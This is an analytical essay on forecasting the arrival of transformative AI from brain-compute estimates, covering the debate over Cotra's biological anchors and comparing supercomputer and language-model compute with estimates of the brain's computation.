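Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, with most of the weight on the neural network anchors. She then projected how much computation the richest AI project could afford each year, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. The probability for a given year is the total weight of the requirements that the project could afford by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a requirement affordable in 2030, 40% to one affordable in 2050 and 30% to one affordable in 2080. The median is then 2050, when the total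 weight first passes 50%.

Cotra's own estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. Strictly, these are the probabilities that somebody could afford the training by each date. She expected them to be too high for the next few years, when developers might lack suitable data or tests, and too low for the distant future, when people would probably have found a different method. She thought these errors might roughly balance, so she treated the probabilities as a rough central estimate.

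### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. In his view, the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a person's general abilities, depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no graph of people's knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power is needed. Ignorance of either is enough to spoil the forecast.

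*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* illustrates this with the brain's energy use. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because people know how cells and chips use energy and can see that the comparison is pointless. They know much less about how a brain and a future AI use computation, so comparing the two on computation looks reasonable. The paper argues that it would look just as bad if people knew more.

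The analogy is a good argument against the claim that AGI needs *about* as much computation as a brain. It is a weaker argument against the claim that this much is enough, since Carlsmith's estimates at least aim to show that some program could do the brain's work with that amount. But Cotra also had to assume that a known training method would find such a program, given enough computation.

Yudkowsky doubted that as well. He suspected that if researchers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain, its performance would level off not far above GPT-3's. He expected them to invent better methods long before they could afford Cotra's, because people who want something look for the cheapest way to get it. He refused to name a median year but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

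These two criticisms are in some tension. If Cotra's method would work, her date is roughly the latest that AGI would arrive, since methods that need less compute can only bring it forward, but if her method would not work, the date could be too early. Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponent raise this problem and conceded that there was "some justice" in it. He then separated the two claims, saying that her calculation provided very little information about when AGI would arrive, and that he also happened to think her dates were too late.

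Yudkowsky added that 2050 was a suspiciously familiar date. According to a joke known as Platt's law, forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's model included a rate of algorithmic progress that nobody could measure well, and he suggested that adjustable numbers like this one had allowed the model to produce the usual forecast.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky later in December 2021 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He used Cotra's work to set a soft upper limit on the date. He argued that somebody might find a method that needed less computing power at any time, but that by the 2050s or 2060s people would probably have enough for an extremely wasteful method and would have had several decades to solve the other problems. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was attacking an assumption that Cotra never made, since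 she had written much the same herself.

Their real disagreement was about whether the wasteful method would work. Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT-3 design to be enough, but he thought something fairly similar was a strong contender. On this reading, the forecast depends less on the brain than on a judgement about how far current methods can go, and neither man had much evidence about that in 2021.

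Karnofsky also found Platt's law unconvincing. Past forecasts did not fit it closely, his own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He even thought Moravec had done well, because someone who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020 would be much closer to the truth than most people if it arrives by the middle of the century. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it judges Moravec's forecast against Karnofsky's own expectations.

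### How much of progress is computing power

In his reply to Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasters' focus on hardware. Progress in AI comes from computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he argued that computing power probably explained more of the progress and deserved most of the modelling effort. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

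Vanessa Kosoy objected that knowledge can keep growing even if the number of researchers stays constant, because their discoveries add up. She asked whether any increase in computing power would let Eliza, an early chatbot that followed simple scripted rules, compete with GPT-3.

Christiano offered some measurements from chess, also in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The program Fritz won the 1995 world computer championship. A modern program could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have made the computation more than a thousand times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed far more than software. But software looks much more important if the aim is to match the best program of 2015, because the old algorithms basically could not reach that level by running on faster machines.

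Forecasters define algorithmic progress as the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Any single rate of progress is therefore a problem, because the saving depends on which level they choose. It is modest for a level that old methods could reach, but practically infinite for one that those methods could never reach.

Yudkowsky made the same point about AI. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, which amounts to about a 50-fold reduction between 2006 and 2021. If algorithms contributed only that much, someone using only 2006 techniques should have been able to match any 2021 system by using 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

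Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested how steady trends could continue despite this. Each algorithm benefits from more computation only up to a point, and researchers find the next one at about the time the old one stops improving. The best available performance would then rise fairly smoothly, even though no single algorithm could produce the whole rise. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms. It has roughly held for language models since 2020, but that is a short period, and most of those models shared a basic design.

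### What the corrected inputs give

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that Cotra's forecast had been right about nearly everything difficult, including that more computation would keep producing better AI, but that her median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

He mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she said she had spent the least time on. It came largely from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

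Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test like image classification, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative system, and improving one might mean solving several separate problems. She chose a rate equivalent to gains of about 30% a year. Alexander puts the actual rate at 200% a year, which means algorithms became three times as efficient every year and the compute requirement halved in under eight months.

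Halving every 16 months would have been a gain of about 70% a year. So Cotra's adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and most of the rest comes from applying the study to a different kind of task. Alexander explains that researchers had already made the easy improvements for AlexNet-level performance, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room for improvement. Christiano's chess figures would have been some warning of this, since they also show faster progress at higher levels of performance.

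Alexander took his figures from John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson extended Cotra's approach by assuming that AI systems would speed up research once they could do some of it, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Both models track effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

According to Alexander, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Suspiciously, the expected growth in effective compute matches the actual growth in physical computation, so Alexander may have copied the wrong number. Crox puts actual growth at about 12-fold and the forecasters' assumption at 2.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms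 account for about three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall on Alexander's numbers and about half on Crox's. Budgets, prices and longer training runs account for the rest.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander puts the distance that the forecasts had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year covers it in 30 years, and growth of 12-fold in 11:

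12 × log(10) / log(2.5) ≈ 30 years, or 2050

12 × log(10) / log(12) ≈ 11 years, or 2031

The real models are more complicated and do not assume one fixed requirement, but these dates are close to Cotra's median and to the one Alexander gives for the corrected model.

Faster growth also makes the brain estimate less important. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, which would take ten years to cover if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but less than four years at 12-fold. Crox expected growth to slow from about 2030, when a single company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its next data centres. If AGI still needed a few more orders of magnitude by then, each one could take many years, and the brain estimate would matter a great deal again.

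### Where the date of 2030 comes from

When Crox put only the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date on which AI could do all the work in the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. Alexander writes that these growth rates give 2030, but he leaves out half of what Crox did.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP of effective compute. Crox started instead from the best AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 FLOP, and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% takes a little over five, which puts the requirement at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's more cautious scenario gave 2035, his most aggressive gave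 2026, and the average was 2030.

Crox admitted that it was hard to find evidence for the figure of 2.5%. His requirement also now comes from a judgement about what recent AI systems can do and an assumption about how much more computation the rest will take, rather than from the brain. The date of 2030 therefore supports Cotra's idea of measuring progress in effective compute much more than it supports her biological anchors.

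Alexander argues that the anchors turned out not to matter much. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and the result barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. He thinks tasks lasting seconds are ruled out because AI systems can already do most of them. He thinks tasks lasting years are probably unnecessary because many employees leave an AI company within a year, and it still gets its work done.

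A critic who replied to him in 2026 thought this cancelling was a bad sign. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. Averaging a plainly irrelevant estimate with one that is equally bad in the other direction does not produce a trustworthy result. The critic compared the method to an economist who predicts ordinary growth only by balancing the Second Coming against the arrival of helpful aliens.

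The critic accepted that rough estimates can work. If a calculation multiplies five numbers and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this works only if every number is roughly right, and averaging several calculations helps only if they are all noisy measurements of the same thing. Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about what AGI requires, and the true requirement could lie outside all of them.

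The two sides also disagree about whether the method of building AI has changed since 2020. Around 2024, developers found that systems did better if they spent more computation working through a problem before answering. The critic regards this as the kind of discovery Yudkowsky predicted, because it improved AI faster than larger training runs alone would have. Alexander thinks it is too small to count as a new paradigm. In support of his view, these systems were still large neural networks trained in broadly the same way. Yudkowsky's more specific guess, that the GPT design would level off not far above GPT-3, looks wrong so far, although later systems did not use the exact design he meant.

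Both arguments also rely on an outcome that nobody has seen. Alexander judges the corrected model by its agreement with what informed people now expect, but those people have watched the same growth in computing power that he put into the model. The critic says Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong, which assumes that AGI will arrive well before 2050. Even if it arrives in 2030, Cotra gave that a chance of nearly 10%, and a single event is weak evidence against a method that produces probabilities.

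The better evidence is about the inputs, which people can check without waiting for AGI. It shows that Cotra greatly underestimated the growth of effective compute, and that a single growth rate, taken mostly from one study, could move her median by a decade or more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed part of this two years after her report. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and objected that she had entered the rate as a fixed number instead of a range. A range would have spread her forecast over more years and given earlier dates a higher probability.

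## What AI systems do with as much computing power as the estimates require

Computers fast enough to meet most estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain have existed for years, and people now run capable AI systems on much less. The abilities of these systems and the amount of computation they use are therefore evidence about how accurate the estimates are.

### When hardware reached each estimate

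The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers (double precision). The fastest machine reached 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997, according to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*. Japan's Earth Simulator was the first to pass 10^13 in measured speed, and TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* gives its speed as 3.6 × 10^13. The previous leader, ASCI White, had already passed 10^13 in theoretical peak speed. TOP500's *November 2002* lists its peak as 1.2 × 10^13 and its measured speed as 7.2 × 10^12.

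Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 between June 2004, when the Earth Simulator still led the TOP500 list, and October 2005. It had reached 4.8 × 10^14 by the time Roadrunner overtook it, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Supercomputer Roadrunner Takes Petaflops Hurdle*. Roadrunner was the first machine to pass 10^15, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^17 in June 2018.

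Single processors took longer. Their makers usually advertise a theoretical peak, often for shorter numbers, which need less circuitry.

| Operations per second | Estimates for the brain | Fastest supercomputer (64-bit, measured) | Single processor (advertised peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988; bottom of Carlsmith's range | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Nvidia P100, 2016 (32-bit) |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L, by October 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 (16-bit) |
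| 10^15 | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022 (8-bit) |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, 1998; top of Carlsmith's range | Summit, 2018 | Cerebras WSE-3, 2024 (16-bit) |

The WSE-3 is an unusual processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer, while a graphics processor takes up a small piece of one.

Comparing 64-bit with 8-bit operations favors the single processors, but short numbers are probably enough for the brain's work, since the highest estimate of a synapse's precision mentioned earlier was about five bits. Roadrunner's owners had already noticed that such programs need less precision. They ran PetaVision, a simulation of the human visual system that needed only 32-bit arithmetic. The announcement, *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008), claimed that this opened the way to "human-like cognitive performance" in computers. Roadrunner was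 as fast as Carlsmith thinks a machine probably needs to be, but no such performance followed for many years.

In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500's November list (2026) had the same top ten systems. LineShine is 22 times as fast as the top of Carlsmith's range requires, but emulating a brain at Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level would require a machine about 4,500 times as fast as LineShine.

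### The computation needed to run a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer multiplies numbers by the model's parameters, the values set in training, and adds the results. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts operations this way.

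Many recent models consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time, so only some of the parameters are active. Mistral Large 4, released by the French company Mistral in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters. For each token, it uses four of its 128 experts and one more that is always active. Gerke's *Large 4* puts the number of active parameters at about 49 billion.

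2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion active parameters, which makes no difference at this level of precision. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, so the true figure is higher for long documents.

The assumed speed of 100 tokens per second is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports 89 tokens per second for a single user of a smaller model with 13 billion active parameters. By the same rule, that takes 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The test machine had four AMD accelerators with a combined advertised peak of about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the model's arithmetic used less than 0.2% of their capacity. When 64 users shared the machine, it produced 1,327 tokens per second in total and used about 2.4% of that capacity. Processors that serve one user spend most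 of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Carlsmith's estimates leave out such delays, so a machine doing 10^13 useful operations per second may need a much higher advertised peak.

Even so, 10^13 FLOP/s is the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a tenth of Moravec's later estimate. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that much computing power could run 100 copies of Mistral Large 4. The model also has far fewer connections than a brain, with 10^12 parameters compared with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. But it uses each active parameter 100 times a second, while an average synapse probably receives at most one spike a second.

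It is less clear what speed would make the comparison fair, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. A model that wrote as fast as people speak, at two or three words a second, would need only a few times 10^11 FLOP/s, but many models write long passages of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

The computation needed for a given level of performance is also falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that, in its developer's own tests, matched the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Pro while using 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, a three- to sixfold reduction within a year. Independent tests might find a smaller reduction.

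### The computation needed to train one

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, the figure behind Cotra's lifetime anchor. Some developers publish the inputs needed to compare their models' training with this figure. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens in the main stage. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because of backpropagation.

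6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is ten times the lifetime figure, and later stages of training added more. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime figure. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, it estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure.

Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed implies that a brain performs between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP in thirty years. Training Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP, yet Grok 4 could not do everything a thirty-year-old can. If a lifetime of brain computation were enough to train a human-level system by current methods, somebody should have trained one by 2025. Either a brain learns more from the same amount of computation, or, as Waltz believed, much of what it needs is present at birth.

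A person also learns from far fewer words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 440 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 75,000 times as many. People also get information other than words through their senses. By Moravec's count of a million detections ten times a second, one eye would send the brain about 6 × 10^15 signals in thirty years of waking life, nearly 200 times the number of tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from. But most of those signals repeat what the eye has just seen, and people born blind learn to speak and reason without them.

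### What the systems can do

The companies with the strongest models generally don't publish the models' sizes, so it is hard to say how much computation their best results require. Models with published sizes are somewhat weaker. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading models on tests of reasoning.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks that software can carry out on a computer, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes AI systems as progressing through tasks that take people hours and about to reach tasks that take a day. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic.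 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model still fails half the time on tasks of its measured length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

Independent results for Mistral Large 4 are more modest. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the model 26 on an index that combines nine tests, including office work, software engineering, scientific research and physics problems. Mistral's previous best model scores 5. At its strongest setting, Mistral Large 4 takes an average of 20 minutes per task. At 10^13 FLOP/s, that comes to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting the text it reads. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in 12 seconds.

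Mistral's own test results look better. According to Gerke, the company says the model solved 18 of 19 computer security problems within 40 minutes and completed 59.9% of the tasks in an office automation test, up from 6.3% for its predecessor. Developers choose which results to publish, so the independent index is the better guide to how much the model can do.

The best results in mathematics have come from systems whose size is secret. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and few adults could solve even one of its six problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them.

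More computation during a task can make up for a smaller model in some kinds of work but not others. DeepSeek found that its Flash model, with 13 billion active parameters, reasons about as well as the Pro model if it can generate more text before answering. It still stores fewer facts because it has fewer parameters, and it does worse on the most complex tasks. A single figure in FLOP/s doesn't show this difference, because it can be the same for a small model that generates more text and a large one that answers quickly.

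Current systems also generally keep the same parameters while they work. They can take notes and reread them, but a model that has done a job a hundred times does not get better at it the way a person does. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions learning during use as a topic for future research. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes an allowance for learning, while the 10^13 FLOP/s for Mistral Large 4 covers only running the finished model. Updating all its active parameters after every token would raise that to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

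Neither the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index nor METR's tasks involve physical work. This is a large omission in a comparison with the brain, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Moravec was thinking of robots when he made his estimate, and a machine that matched a person by his standard would have to be able to both write a report and walk through a crowded room.

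### How much they owe to neuroscience

The basic idea of a neural network came from the study of the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple units that fire when enough of their inputs are active. The units in today's networks are derived from theirs, but have adjustable weights instead of fixed connections.

Neuroscience also influenced how computers process images. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one small part of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge over a slightly wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program he published in 1980. The image classifiers Carlsmith used in his estimates have a similar structure, although engineers train them with backpropagation.

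Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, draws heavily on psychologists' work on how animals learn. It also influenced neuroscience. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that some dopamine-releasing neurons behave much like an error signal that computer scientists had already invented for this kind of learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models.

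All these ideas were available by 1996 or soon after, and none of them explains how a brain thinks. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its attention mechanism lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text, but it resembles human attention mainly in name. The changes DeepSeek made for its 2026 models have engineering purposes. One stores earlier text in compressed form to save memory and computation, another stops numbers from growing too large during training, and a third makes the model learn faster.

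Engineers therefore did not need to answer most of the questions that were open in neuroscience in 1996. They built these systems without knowing what dendrites compute, whether the brain relies on the timing of spikes, or how it learns from its mistakes. Forste and others worried, correctly, that hardware was advancing faster than knowledge of the brain, but that knowledge mattered less than they expected, at least for work done on a computer.

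### Whether the low estimates were right

One interpretation is that Moravec and others who gave low estimates were roughly right about the hardware, and that the programs came later. Models that need about 10^13 FLOP/s can do a lot of skilled work, and newer ones do the same work with less computing power.

The speeds of past supercomputers only partly fit this account. The table shows how fast they could have run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and how long the main stage of its training would have taken, if they had sustained their full Linpack speed.

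| Machine | Year | Tokens per second | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 370 | 8,600 years |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 10,000 | 300 years |
| Summit | 2018 | 1.2 million | 2.5 years |
| LineShine | 2026 | 22 million | 51 days |

The Earth Simulator had about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for the model's 1.6 trillion parameters at four bytes each. It would have run the model more slowly than the table suggests, because it would often have had to wait for data. But its owners could probably have used the finished model if somebody had given them a copy in 2002. They could not have produced it themselves, even if they had known exactly how, because they lacked the computing power to train it. The program was therefore missing partly for lack of ideas and partly for lack of training compute.

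A sceptic can answer that the comparison means very little, because these systems do only some of what a brain does. If doing some of a brain's tasks were enough to show how much computing power it needs, a pocket calculator would show that it needs only 10 FLOP/s. The sceptic can add that the models learned from an enormous quantity of text written by people, so much of the thinking behind their answers took place in human brains and is left out of the FLOP count.

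The point about text is a strong objection to comparing training with a human lifetime, but a weaker one to the figure for running compute. This is because a model runs at 10^13 FLOP/s however it acquired its abilities, and it can write programs to specifications that do not appear in its training data.

The problem of uneven abilities is harder to resolve, but Carlsmith's functional method gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Suppose that the work a language model can do as well as a person would occupy 1% of a brain. Dividing 10^13 FLOP/s by 1% gives 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate exceeds 10^17 only if this work uses less than a ten-thousandth of the brain, or about 8.6 million neurons, which seems too few for writing software, summarising legal documents and conversing in dozens of languages. These percentages are made up, though, as they were for image classifiers.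 The models also make mistakes that a competent person would not, so fully matching people even at this work may take more computation.

The true requirement could still be much higher than 10^15 FLOP/s, which might explain the gaps in what current systems can do. Brains are good at learning from a few examples, improving lastingly with practice and making skilled movements. The brain's extra synapses, and perhaps its dendrites, may serve these abilities. If a single neuron does as much computation as Beniaguev's seven-layer network, a brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and no existing computer comes close to that.

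The systems' failures are poor evidence that the brain's work takes more computing power, however, because they have other possible causes. A developer who thought that running compute was the obstacle could build a model with 100 times as many active parameters, and LineShine has enough arithmetic to run it at 200,000 tokens per second. But training it, even on the same 33 trillion tokens, would take about 10^27 FLOP, or 14 years on LineShine. Nobody has therefore tested what a network that uses 10^15 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second can do after training in proportion to its size. DeepSeek's results also suggest that models of the present size have not reached their limit, since a smaller one caught up with a larger one within a year. It would be much better evidence if abilities stopped improving at a given size despite better training and more varied data.
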